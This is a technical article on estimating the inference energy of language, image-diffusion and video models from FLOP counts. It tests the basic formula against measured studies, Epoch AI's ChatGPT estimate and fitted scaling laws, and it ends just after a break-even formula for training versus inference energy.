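Counting FLOPs gives an estimate of a language model's energy use from only the model's size and the length of its answers. Unlike the rated-power method, it doesn't require the running time, so it works even for models that haven't been built yet. The estimate is far too low when a GPU serves one user at a time, and closer when the GPU processes many requests at once. More careful versions correct for how fast chips actually run, and most of their accuracy comes from that correction.

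### The formula and its assumptions

The basic calculation takes the time a chip would need at full speed and multiplies it by the chip's rated power:

energy = FLOPs / peak FLOP/s × rated power

It relies on three assumptions:

1. The model needs about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. A dense model multiplies every weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes one multiplication and one addition.
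2. The chip calculates at the top speed on its data sheet for the whole job.
3. The chip draws its rated power throughout.

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) used this method to track the energy needs of image and language models over about a decade. It divided a model's FLOPs by the FLOPs a chip can do per joule, which is the same calculation in a different order.

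The assumption of 2 FLOPs per parameter is the safest. It leaves out attention, the step that compares each new token with the earlier ones, but attention adds little arithmetic when the text is short. For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, it adds about 7% when there are 2,000 earlier tokens.

Peak speed is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit precision, but according to a footnote in the data sheet, this figure applies only "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips weights that are zero. The mode works only if the developer has set half of the model's weights to zero in a regular pattern. For an ordinary model, the peak is half as high, about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so using the listed figure halves the energy estimate.

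At 700 W, an H100 running at this peak would do about 1.4 trillion FLOPs per joule. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* suggests using 2 trillion, which is more than the H100 could reach in 16-bit precision even if all three assumptions held.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, each token takes 16 billion FLOPs. The H100 would finish them in about 16 microseconds (µs) and use 0.011 J, so a 500-token answer would use under 6 J.

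### Why the estimated time is too short

The same model has 16 GB of weights in 16-bit precision, and the GPU has to read all of them from memory to produce a token. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes 4.8 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. A single user can therefore get at most about 210 tokens a second from this GPU, while the formula implies 62,000.

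The energy estimate is wrong by nearly as much. If the GPU draws 350 W while it waits for the weights, each token uses about 1.7 J, or roughly 150 times the 0.011 J that the formula gives. (The 350 W is an assumption, chosen because it is half the rated power.)

Batching narrows the gap. The arithmetic grows with every request but the time for reading the weights doesn't, so at some batch size the two take equally long:

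batch size = (peak FLOP/s × bytes per weight) / (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the H100 in 16-bit precision, this comes to about 295 requests. The number of parameters cancels out, so a dense model of any size needs the same batch size. Switching to 8-bit weights doesn't change the batch size either, since it halves the bytes and doubles the peak speed.

The calculation so far leaves out the time to read the KV caches. Each request has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce this time per request. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 KB per token, or 262 MB for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. The H100 takes about 78 µs to read that much, almost five times as long as the arithmetic for the new token.

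The table shows the minimum time per token for conversations of that length, if the memory always runs at full speed:

| Batch size | Reading weights, per token (µs) | Reading KV cache, per token (µs) | Total reading time / arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,776 | 78 | 300 |
| 32 | 149 | 78 | 14 |
| 128 | 37 | 78 | 7 |
| 240 | 20 | 78 | 6 |

Increasing the batch from one request to 128 removes most of the error, but increasing it from 128 to 240 hardly helps, because by then the GPU spends most of its time on the caches. A much larger batch wouldn't fit in memory, since the weights and 240 such caches already take up about 79 GB of the H100's 80 GB.

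Shorter conversations have smaller caches, but once a conversation passes about 410 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than the 16 µs of arithmetic, even without counting the time to read the weights. Prefill is mostly compute-bound, so the formula should work better when a model reads a long document and writes one line than when it writes an essay.

### Two errors in opposite directions

The formula makes one error about time and another about power. Dividing the estimate by the true energy separates them:

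estimate / true energy = (ideal time / real time) × (rated power / real power)

The time ratio is below 1 because no chip can work faster than its peak speed. The power ratio is usually above 1 because a GPU draws less than its rated power while waiting for memory. Multiplying rated power by the real running time involves only the power ratio, so it overestimates a language model's energy. The FLOP formula involves both ratios, and the time ratio is usually small enough to make the estimate too low.

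The equation can also be written with two kinds of utilisation, since the ideal time divided by the real time is the share of peak FLOP/s that the chip reaches:

estimate / true energy = share of peak FLOP/s / share of rated power

The estimate is correct when the two shares are equal, even if both are low. In training runs by Enskat and Wiesner, an AMD MI210 with a batch size of one reached 1.2% of its peak FLOP/s and drew 24% of its 300 W rating, so the formula would give one twentieth of the true energy. With a batch size of 128, the shares were 44.3% and 49%, and the formula would be only 10% too low. The chip drew about half the power the formula assumes, but it also ran at slightly less than half the assumed speed, so the two errors almost cancelled out.

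When the batch is small, a GPU's power can't fall far enough to make the estimate accurate. In the single-user example, the GPU runs at 0.3% of its peak speed, but static power alone keeps its power draw far above 0.3% of its rated power.

### A test on recorded requests

In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with measured GPU energy. They used recorded prompt and answer lengths from three sets of real requests, one from a chat service and two from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They grouped requests of similar length, ran each group on an Nvidia RTX A6000 in the largest batches that fitted in its memory, and added up the energy. They ran the whole procedure twice, first with plain PyTorch, a general-purpose AI library, and then with vLLM, widely used software for serving language models.

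| Requests | Mean prompt (tokens) | Mean answer (tokens) | Measured energy above the ideal, PyTorch | Measured energy above the ideal, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT chat | 257 | 35 | 507% | 64% |
| Azure conversation | 1,632 | 106 | 490% | 64% |
| Azure code | 2,511 | 23 | 103% | 27% |

With vLLM, the formula's estimate came much closer to the measured energy than it would for a single user. This was mostly because every request was available from the start, so vLLM could always fill its batches, and because the answers were short compared with the prompts, which made prefill a large part of the work. The gap was smallest for code, where the average prompt was over 100 times as long as the answer. The formula would be less accurate for a chatbot that writes several hundred tokens in reply to a short question.

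The 27–64% range appears to rest on too high a peak speed, though. Fernandez and colleagues took the A6000's peak as 309.7 trillion FLOP/s, the "tensor performance" in the NVIDIA (2022) data sheet. That figure seems to assume sparsity. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, lists it as "with sparsity", and Gigabyte, which sells the card, has a footnote on its product page, *NVIDIA RTX A6000 (Rev. 1.0)*, about peak rates that use the sparsity feature. The models tested were dense, so if the figure does assume sparsity, the correct peak is about 155 trillion FLOP/s and the ideal energy is twice as high.

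If the ideal is doubled, the measured energy with vLLM would be 18% below it for the two sets of conversations and 37% below it for code. Plain PyTorch would be within about 1% of the ideal for code. A GPU can use less energy than the formula gives, but only if it reaches a larger share of its peak speed than of its rated power. That is hard to believe for unoptimised software on a card that other work easily pushes to its power limit. The operation counts, which came from a profiling tool, or the energy readings probably contain another error that partly offsets the one in the peak speed.

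The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how large the formula's error is. But vLLM used 38–73% less energy than plain PyTorch for the same requests, and that comparison doesn't depend on the ideal. A FLOP count can't show this saving, because the model and the tokens are the same in both cases.

### The same operations, different energy

Other tests by Fernandez and colleagues changed the energy while leaving the number of operations almost the same. With Llama 3.1 8B handling one request at a time, splitting the model across two GPUs instead of one produced the answer 40% sooner but used 29% more energy. Four GPUs produced it 61% sooner than one and used 55% more energy. They shared the same arithmetic but took more than a quarter of the time that one GPU needed.

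They also compared two models with about a billion active parameters each. OLMo 1B is dense, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. The formula gives nearly equal energy estimates for the two, but OLMoE used up to 54% more. The group traced the difference to the program that runs the expert layers, which was 20% slower than the dense model's equivalent at batch size 1 and 63% slower at batch size 8.

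More operations can mean less energy. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This adds arithmetic because the small model also has to run and some of its predictions are wrong. But the GPU reads the large model's weights once for several tokens, which cut energy by up to 29% with small batches. At a batch size of 128, the GPU already had enough arithmetic to do, and speculative decoding used 26% more energy than ordinary decoding. An estimate based on FLOPs would have given the correct direction of change only with the large batch.

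### Whether FLOPs put models in the right order

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which one uses less energy. Estimates that are far too low could still show this if the error were the same for every model. Researchers disagree about how well such comparisons work, partly because they tested different kinds of models in different conditions.

Henderson, Hu and colleagues measured more than 20 image models in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (2020) and concluded that neither FLOPs nor parameter count correlated strongly with energy. Desislavov and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly, saying that FLOPs and energy were closely related among models of the same architecture but less closely across different architectures.

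Yang and colleagues' measurements of 1,200 image classifiers contradict the broader conclusion. On an A100, energy per image had a correlation of 0.87 with FLOPs and 0.66 with parameter count. They criticise the earlier test for running every model at batch size 1, which leaves a modern GPU mostly idle and favours large models. A small model and a large one may then take similar time and energy, even though the large one does far more arithmetic.

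The number of activations, the intermediate values a network passes from layer to layer, was the best predictor of energy in their data, ahead of both FLOPs and parameters, with a correlation of 0.90. The difference from 0.87 is small, but it fits the idea that energy use depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic.

A correlation of 0.87 does not measure the size of the errors. When Yang and colleagues applied the formula to their models, its estimates averaged about a third of the measured energy, and the worst were nearly 40 times too low. If every estimate had been exactly three times too low, the correlation would have been perfect. The variation in the error is a more serious problem for ranking, since a model whose energy is underestimated 40-fold can look more efficient than many that use far less. Even a rough estimate can separate models whose energy use differs greatly, though,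 and the energy use of these models ranged over a factor of about 10,000.

At their most efficient batch sizes, these classifiers drew nearly the A100's rated power, so the power ratio is near 1. A threefold error would then mean they typically reached about a third of peak speed.

Language models have had fewer tests of this kind. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) made small versions of GraphCodeBERT, a language model that classifies program code, and measured their energy use on an RTX 4090. Models with more FLOPs generally used more energy when spotting security flaws, but FLOPs and energy had no clear relationship when the task was recognising duplicated code. One model with 0.20 billion FLOPs per pass used 8,001 J in the test, while another with 2.4 billion used 4,423 J.

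Part of the contrast is probably due to depth, since the duplicate-detection models all had a single layer and the others had varying numbers. Layers run one after another, so extra layers add time and energy as well as FLOPs. The models were also tiny, typically about 3 MB, which is too small to keep a powerful GPU's arithmetic units busy. Their results are a good reason to be cautious about relying on FLOPs for small classifiers on large GPUs, but they don't show how FLOPs would rank chatbots by energy use.

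Barba Roque and colleagues used an automatic search to find small models that were still accurate. The duplicate detectors it found used a median of 5,356 J when the search minimised FLOPs and 3,605 J when it minimised energy predicted from earlier measurements, although the second group needed more FLOPs. For security-flaw detectors, where FLOPs already followed energy fairly well, switching to predicted energy brought no significant improvement.

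Some objections to estimating energy from FLOPs are based on training. In *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy*, del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) reject FLOPs as a stand-in for energy, but they measured the training of image classifiers, so their result doesn't transfer directly to a language model writing an answer. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues object more generally in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2022), which Fernandez and colleagues cite, that different measures of a model's efficiency can correlate poorly, so a model that looks efficient by one measure may be inefficient by another.

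Desislavov and colleagues accept that the formula is imprecise but defend it for long-term trends. Their strongest argument is the size of the changes they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, needed 1.42 billion FLOPs per image, while the most accurate classifier in 2021 needed 1,040 billion. An increase of about 700-fold would still be clear even if each estimate were off by a factor of three. For some newer GPUs, they also replaced the peak speed with a lower, more realistic value before estimating energy.

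This defence works as long as the error stays constant over time, but for language models it may well grow. Without sparsity, the A6000 can do about 200 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The newer H100 can do about 295, so a chat model needs a larger batch to use its full computing speed. The formula would count all of the H100's extra speed, even where memory prevents the model from using it.

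### Epoch AI's estimate for ChatGPT

Defenders of FLOP counts can also correct the formula. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. OpenAI hadn't published the model's size, so the calculation starts with assumptions about the model and the answer:

1. GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 200 billion FLOPs.
2. A typical answer has 500 tokens, which brings the total to 100 trillion FLOPs.
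3. An H100 at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s would need about 0.1 seconds.
4. Each H100, with its share of the server and the data centre, can draw up to 1,500 W. Over 0.1 seconds that is 150 J, or 0.04 Wh.

So far, this is the basic formula with a wider measurement boundary. Epoch AI then assumes that the GPUs reach only 10% of their peak speed, which raises the time to one second, and that the equipment draws 70% of its maximum power. The result is 1,050 J, or about 0.3 Wh, which is seven times the estimate without these two assumptions.

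The 70% comes from tests at Microsoft, in which GPUs running language models usually drew 60–80% of their rated power. The 10% is harder to check, but Epoch AI supports it using prices. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion FLOPs per token. An H100 that cost $2 an hour to rent and ran at its full 8-bit speed could produce a million tokens for about 22 cents. Companies charged an average of $3.50 per million. If they made no profit and GPU rental was their only cost, their GPUs ran at about 6% of peak.

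That is 6% of the 8-bit peak. The energy calculation uses the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, and against that the figure is about 13%, so 10% looks reasonable. Profits or other costs would mean that the GPUs ran faster than this and that the true energy was lower. The memory calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives a similar result. With 128 conversations of 2,000 tokens, the GPU could reach at most about 14% of its peak during decode.

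A correction of this kind applies only to servers about as busy as the ones it came from. With a single user, the same H100 reaches about 0.3% of peak, so assuming 10% would underestimate the time by a factor of 30. The same correction also can't describe both processing the prompt and generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that a 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer uses about 2.4 Wh. Applying the 10% and 70% factors to every prompt token would give more than twice as much, even without the extra attention arithmetic that long prompts need.

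The assumptions about the model and the answer matter as much as those about the hardware. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters, a deliberately high value, and an answer of 500 tokens, nearly twice the average length in a large collection of chatbot answers. An earlier estimate of 3 Wh per query, which many news reports repeated, assumed prompts of 4,000 tokens and answers of 2,000. Epoch AI gives those token counts as the main reason its own figure is ten times lower. It says other reasonable assumptions could lower its estimate to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh.

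Sam Altman's later figure of 0.34 Wh is close to the estimate of 0.3 Wh. This is encouraging for the method but can't confirm the individual assumptions, because high guesses for the model's size and the answer's length could have offset something the estimate left out.

### Fitting the formula to measurements

Researchers can also take the correction directly from measured energy. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, estimate the GPU energy of a request on an H100 as the sum of two parts:

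energy = FLOPs × energy per FLOP + bits moved × energy per bit × correction

They use 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules for each bit that the GPU reads from or writes to its main memory. Including memory traffic should fix the largest fault of the basic formula. Their model of the KV cache also captures how long answers become more expensive. Each new token has to look back at the prompt and at all the output so far, so for a prompt of T_in tokens and an answer of T_out tokens, the number of cached tokens the GPU reads is:

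T_in × T_out + T_out × (T_out − 1) / 2

A prompt and an answer of 500 tokens each require about 375,000 reads. Doubling the answer to 1,000 tokens raises the number to about 1 million, because the part that depends only on the answer grows with the square of its length.

Vartziotis and colleagues compared their estimates with published measurements for four model sizes, all with 500 tokens in and 500 out. The last column adds the basic formula for an H100, with 2 FLOPs per parameter and 700 W:

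| Parameters (billions) | Measured (Wh) | Fitted estimate (Wh) | Error of fitted estimate | Basic formula (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0093 | 0.0118 | 27% | 0.0031 |
| 24 | 0.0263 | 0.0324 | 23% | 0.0094 |
| 70 | 0.1792 | 0.1707 | 5% | 0.0275 |
| 72 | 0.2333 | 0.1707 | 27% | 0.0283 |

The basic formula's estimates are three to eight times too low, consistent with the sevenfold correction in the ChatGPT estimate. The fitted estimates are all within 27% of the measured values. However, Vartziotis and colleagues fitted their correction factors to measurements from the same study they used for this comparison. The errors therefore show how well the method can fit known results, and they may be larger for a new model or server.

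Some of the fit also comes from values that don't describe inference well. The method counts 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, the usual figure for training, which includes computing how to adjust the weights. Inference needs about 2. The extra FLOPs triple the estimated energy for arithmetic and may compensate for other energy use, such as reading the weights, which the method treats as negligible. At 11.68 picojoules per bit, reading all 16 GB for one user would take about 1.5 J per token, or 750 J for a 500-token answer. The fitted estimate for the whole request is 42 J, so the fit must describe a GPU that shares each read of the weights among many requests. It shouldn't be used for a model with one user.

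The models in the 70-billion and 72-billion rows differ by 3% in parameters but by 30% in measured energy, a gap that no correction based on size can explain. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to estimate. The simplest version of the method uses total parameters, so its estimate of energy per token for GPT-OSS 120B is 1.7 times its estimate for Llama 3.3 70B. But GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion of its parameters per token and would need far fewer FLOPs than Llama.

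*MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, uses EcoLogits, a tool that estimates energy from a model's parameters and the number of tokens it writes. To check the tool's estimates, the team also measured 31 of the benchmark's runs with CodeCarbon. The runs covered four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. EcoLogits wasn't fitted to these measurements, as far as its description shows.

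The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, so the typical estimate was close, but the ratios for individual runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. Hardware explained some of the spread. EcoLogits assumes a GPU like the A100, and on A100s the median ratio was 1.03. On the T4, a small GPU rated at 70 W, it was 0.63, so the estimates were typically about 60% too high.

The largest errors came from long prompts. In three runs, models read documents of around 19,000 words and listed their topics in about 42 tokens, and the measured energy was 1.9 to 9.1 times the estimate. EcoLogits counts only output tokens, so it left out nearly all the computation. When models wrote longer summaries of the same documents, the measured energy was close to the estimate. Counting prompt tokens would reduce this error, but they need their own correction factor because a token usually takes less energy to read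 than to write.

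## Diffusion models: measured energy and operation counts

The basic FLOP formula gives roughly half of the measured energy for an image generator that makes one picture at a time, but its estimate can be about 150 times too low for a language model serving one user. The estimate is closer for the image generator because the GPU does more arithmetic with each weight it reads from memory.

### Why arithmetic takes most of the time

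Most recent image generators are transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They divide the picture into patches, typically 16 pixels wide and 16 high, and treat each patch as a token, so a 1024×1024 image has 4,096 tokens. In each denoising step, the GPU reads the weights once and applies them to every token. A language model writing answers would need thousands of users at once to use each weight that often. (Older generators use a U-Net, a network built mainly from small filters that slide across the picture. It also applies each weight in many places.)

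Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, calculate how many tokens a GPU needs before arithmetic takes longer than memory traffic. For the H100, they get 295 tokens for attention and 590 for the other large layers. The A100 needs about half as many because its arithmetic is slower relative to its memory. A single image of ordinary size exceeds these thresholds, and a short video exceeds them many times over.

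Each step also requires the same amount of computation, because the number of tokens doesn't change and there is no growing KV cache.

### Measured energy per image

Energy per image is the batch's energy divided by the number of images in it. An equal split is fairer for images than for chat responses, because all the images in a batch have the same size and go through the same number of steps.

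In their 2026 study, Chung and colleagues measured image models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, each at its most efficient setting on a B200 GPU. Energy per image varied by a factor of 20. Parameter count predicted energy poorly. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. They attribute this largely to the number of steps, 50 for Hunyuan-DiT and 28 for Stable Diffusion. Steps can't be the whole explanation, because Hunyuan-DiT takes only 1.8 times as many steps while Stable Diffusion has 5.4 times as many parameters, so a simple FLOP count for images of the same size would be higher for Stable Diffusion. Differences in guidance or in how well each program uses the GPU may account for the rest.

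In the earlier ML.ENERGY tests by Chung and colleagues, image generators used about as much energy as large language models such as Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Image generators draw more power, and a service can't batch as many requests because each image already takes a long time. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo has the same size and architecture as Stable Diffusion XL, but it used much less energy because its developers tuned it for 512×512 images instead of 1024×1024.

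Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, measured the energy use of 17 image models on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090. The median image took 0.086 Wh with the most efficient model and 4.08 Wh with the least efficient. Longer prompts did not significantly change energy use. Using more energy didn't reliably give better pictures. A version of Stable Diffusion 3 tuned to need few steps had the best quality score and used little energy. The least efficient model, Lumina, had the worst score, mainly because it is poor at small images.

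### Counting the operations

Iyengar and colleagues add up the FLOPs for the three parts of an image request, where T is the number of denoising steps:

FLOPs = FLOPs for text encoding + T × FLOPs per denoising step + FLOPs for decoding

For the denoising part of a transformer, they adapt a formula that Jared Kaplan and colleagues devised for language models:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × P + 2 × L × d × n

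P is the number of parameters used for each token, L the number of tokens, d the width of the attention layers and n the number of layers. The formula gives the FLOPs for one token, so a whole step needs L times as many. The paper includes this multiplication by L in its appendix but not in its main text.

Flux, an open image model, processes 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens at 1024×1024, or 4,608 in all. Each token needs about 14.5 billion FLOPs per step, so one step takes about 67 trillion. Using the formula's per-token result as the count for a whole step would therefore understate it by a factor of 4,608.

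The last term of the formula also suits language models better than image models. A token in a language model attends only to the tokens before it, on average half the text, while an image token attends to the whole image. Delavande and colleagues therefore count twice as many FLOPs for this term. Doubling it for Flux at 1024×1024 would add 11% to the model's total FLOPs.

### Fitting energy to FLOPs

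Iyengar and colleagues measured the energy use of four models: Flux, Qwen-Image, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the older Stable Diffusion 2, which is a U-Net. They tested three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, A4000 and A6000), four image sizes from 256×256 to 1024×1024, 10 to 50 denoising steps, and 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, with and without guidance. They generated one image at a time, used CodeCarbon to read the GPU's power once a second, and subtracted the idle power.

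The law they fitted to these measurements is:

log E = log A + α × log(FLOPs × 2^g) + b_precision + b_GPU + b_size × log(pixels / 256)

Here E is energy, and g is 1 with guidance, which runs the network twice, and 0 without it. The term b_precision applies only to 32-bit numbers, and b_GPU only to GPUs other than the A100. The last term accounts for GPU efficiency varying with image size. Because the law uses logarithms, each term multiplies the energy by a factor. Iyengar and colleagues fitted A, α and the b values by linear regression. They ignored text encoding and decoding, which together made up less than a tenth of the FLOPs in the three transformers.

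If α is 1, doubling the FLOPs doubles the energy. A fit across the A100 and the A6000 gave an α of 0.997 for Flux and 0.989 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The law is more accurate than the basic formula because its constant A is fitted to measured energy. The basic formula assumes that an A100 uses 400 W to do 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.3 J per trillion FLOPs. If the GPU reaches only half its peak speed, the fitted A is larger and the estimate is still right. This works as long as the GPU reaches about the same share of its peak speed every time, which is more likely when the work is compute-bound.

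### An example: larger images and more steps

Flux used 1,030 J (0.29 Wh) on the A100 to generate a 512×512 image in 20 steps, at 16-bit precision and without guidance.

1. The number of image tokens rises from 1,024 to 4,096. The 512 text tokens stay the same, so the total only triples, from 1,536 to 4,608.
2. The FLOPs per step rise from 20.7 to 66.9 trillion, or 3.24 times. This is slightly more than triple because each token has more tokens to look at.
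3. Doubling the steps brings the factor to 6.48.
4. If energy is proportional to FLOPs, the image should take about 6,670 J.

The estimate is 7% above the measured energy of 6,250 J. Multiplying the pixels by the steps would give eight times the energy, or 8,240 J, which is 32% too high.

### How large the errors are

Iyengar and colleagues first tested the law on one model and one GPU at a time, fitting it to half of the measurements and predicting the other half. The law explained over 90% of the variation in energy (R² above 0.9). Its predictions could still have sizeable errors, because energy use varied so much across settings. Flux used about 400 times as much energy at its most demanding setting as at its lightest.

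They also fitted the law to some models and tested it on another. When they fitted it to the three transformers and predicted the energy of the U-Net, the correlation between predicted and measured energy stayed above 0.9, though the predictions were less precise. The paper's own measurements and FLOP formulas give a better idea of the size of the errors. The table shows joules per trillion FLOPs on the A100, for 20 steps in 16-bit precision without guidance:

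| Model | Tokens at 256×256 | J at 256×256 | J at 512×512 | J at 1024×1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 768 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 589 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 268 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

At 1024×1024, the three models use fairly similar amounts of energy per FLOP. A constant taken from Qwen-Image would underestimate Stable Diffusion's energy use by about a quarter. At 256×256, the models differ by almost a factor of two. Qwen-Image has only 268 tokens at that size, below one of the A100's two thresholds, and it uses more than twice as much energy per FLOP as it does for large images. Flux always adds 512 text tokens, so even its smallest images keep the GPU busy.

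The error from converting an estimate from one GPU to another seems to be similar in size. For the same work, the A6000 used about 57% more energy than the A100 with Flux and 36% more with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Applying Flux's factor to Stable Diffusion 3.5 would overestimate its energy use by about 15%. Rated power and peak speed alone suggest a factor of about 1.5, so a data sheet gives a fair estimate when no measurements exist. The law can't cover a new GPU until someone has measured at least one model on it.

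### What the law leaves out

For Stable Diffusion 2, a small model, doubling the steps from 10 to 20 at 1024×1024 raised the energy per image by only 70%, from 199 to 338 J. Each extra step added about 14 J, which leaves about 58 J for the parts that run once. Those parts used 29% of the energy for a ten-step image, so they can't be safely ignored for this model as they can for Flux.

Guidance doubles the FLOPs, and with Flux it also doubled the energy. With Stable Diffusion 2 at 256×256 and 20 steps, it added only 25%, probably because generating one small image without guidance left much of the GPU unused. The effect of precision also depends on the model. Switching to 32-bit numbers leaves the FLOP count unchanged, but for 20-step images at 1024×1024 it multiplied the energy by 7.7 with Flux and by 4.1 with Stable Diffusion 2, so a single value of b_precision can't fit both models.

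Many newer generators need only a few steps, while the tests by Iyengar and colleagues begin at ten. Results from Bertazzini and colleagues suggest that FLOPs would be a worse guide for these generators. Going from 512×512 to 1024×1024 quadruples the pixels, but it multiplied the energy by 2.88 for Stable Diffusion XL and by only 1.33 to 1.61 for five faster versions of the same model. With so few steps, text encoding and other work that doesn't depend on image size make up more of the total. These energy figures, measured with CodeCarbon, also include the CPU and memory.

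For the other models in the test, the increase in energy use ranged from none to a factor of 4.75. Only PixArt models showed no increase. Bertazzini and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, but the software may have made every square picture at one internal size and then resized it, as PixArt's standard software can. Flux's energy use rose by a factor of only 1.5, compared with about three on the A100. Its 17 billion parameters don't fit in an RTX 4090's memory at 16-bit precision, so the computer probably spent much of its energy moving weights, which takes as long for a small picture as for a large one.

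The same study found that storing weights as 8-bit numbers usually increased energy use, by up to 65%. The GPU has to convert the 8-bit weights before using them, and their smaller size mainly reduces memory traffic, which isn't the bottleneck here.

The law also has no term for batch size, and it covers only the GPU's energy above idle, so it is better suited to comparing image sizes or step counts for one model than to estimating a service's total electricity use.

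### Video

A video has many more tokens than an image. Delavande and colleagues studied Wan 2.1, an open video generator, mainly in its version with 1.3 billion parameters. It compresses the frames in groups of about four, so the number of tokens is:

tokens = (1 + frames / 4) × (height / 16) × (width / 16)

A clip of 81 frames at 720×1280, which lasts about five seconds, has 76,500 tokens. Attention compares each token with every other, so this part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. It accounts for about a fifth of the FLOPs for a 1024×1024 Flux image, counted in full, but over four fifths for this clip.

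When attention dominates, doubling the number of frames nearly quadruples the energy, and doubling both height and width multiplies it by nearly 16. Real increases are somewhat smaller because computation in the other layers grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. By the paper's FLOP formula, going from 40 to 80 frames at 720×1280 takes 3.2 times as many operations, and going from 360×640 to 720×1280 takes about 11 times as many.

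To turn FLOPs into energy, Delavande and colleagues assume that the H100 draws its rated 700 W throughout and reaches 45.6% of its peak FLOP/s, a share they fitted to measured running times. Generating the 81-frame clip with 50 steps and guidance takes about 183,000 trillion FLOPs. At 45.6% of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 700 W, this should take 406 seconds and use 79 Wh. The measured values were 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh.

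The tests covered 1 to 200 steps, 4 to 100 frames and frame sizes from 256×256 to 3520×1980. The average energy error was 1.9% when varying steps, 6.6% when varying frames and 11.6% when varying frame size. These errors are small, but the fitted 45.6% may not be the GPU's true share of peak throughput. The paper's listed layer sizes would give the network over 2 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion, so its FLOP counts are probably too high. If so, the fitted share is also too high, and the two errors largely cancel out in the energy estimate.

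They also measured seven models at their default settings. The last column divides GPU energy by time:

| Model | Steps | Frame size | Frames | Time (s) | GPU energy (Wh) | Average power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 14B | 50 | 720×1280 | 81 | 1,875 | 359.7 | 691 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 50 | 720×1280 | 81 | 410 | 78.8 | 692 |
| Mochi 1 | 64 | 480×848 | 84 | 263 | 44.7 | 612 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480×720 | 49 | 124 | 21.6 | 627 |
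| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480×720 | 49 | 50.6 | 8.3 | 591 |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512×704 | 121 | 9.7 | 3.16 | 1,173 |
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512×512 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 609 |

With the CPU and memory included, the totals range from 0.14 to 415 Wh, a factor of about 3,000. The time and energy given for LTX-Video imply more power than an H100 can draw, so one of the two is probably wrong. For the other six models, multiplying rated power by time would overestimate the energy by at most 19%, even though the GPU handled one video at a time.

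Parameter counts are a poor guide to energy use here too. The larger Wan model has almost 11 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but used only 4.6 times as much energy for a clip of the same size. Doubling the width of a network's layers roughly quadruples its parameters, but only doubles the computation needed to compare tokens.

Chung and colleagues (2026) found a narrower range, from 26 kJ to 1.16 MJ per video, or about 7 to 320 Wh. HunyuanVideo, which makes 129 frames at 720p, used the most energy. It used four times as much as Wan 2.1 14B, which puts Wan at about 80 Wh, far below the 360 Wh that Delavande and colleagues measured. Frame size probably explains most of this gap, since Chung and colleagues ran Wan at 480×832 and Delavande and colleagues used frames with 2.3 times as many pixels. For the same number of frames, the larger size should take between 2.3 times as much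 energy (if energy grows in proportion to pixel count) and 5.3 times as much (if it grows with the square). The actual ratio is about 4.5. The GPUs also differed, but when Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the H100 at equal time limits, the B200's median energy saving was only 4% for video and 15% for images.

A commercial service might use less energy than measured in these tests. Delavande and colleagues ran Wan with its public software, which recalculates everything at every step. They cite the model's developers, who report that reusing some results between steps speeds up generation by a factor of up to 1.62, and using lower-precision numbers by about 1.27. A FLOP count would reflect the reuse only if it left out the skipped operations, and it would not reflect the speedup from lower precision.

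## What training energy can and cannot say about inference

When developers publish an energy figure for a language model, it usually covers training. People who use that figure to judge the model's energy use at inference may be assuming that training a model uses most of its energy, that training energy predicts energy per answer, and that the amount of computation gives a good estimate of training energy. These are separate claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

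### When inference overtakes training

A developer trains a model once, but every request uses energy for inference. Which costs more depends on the number of requests. The two are equal at the break-even point:

break-even requests = training energy / energy per request

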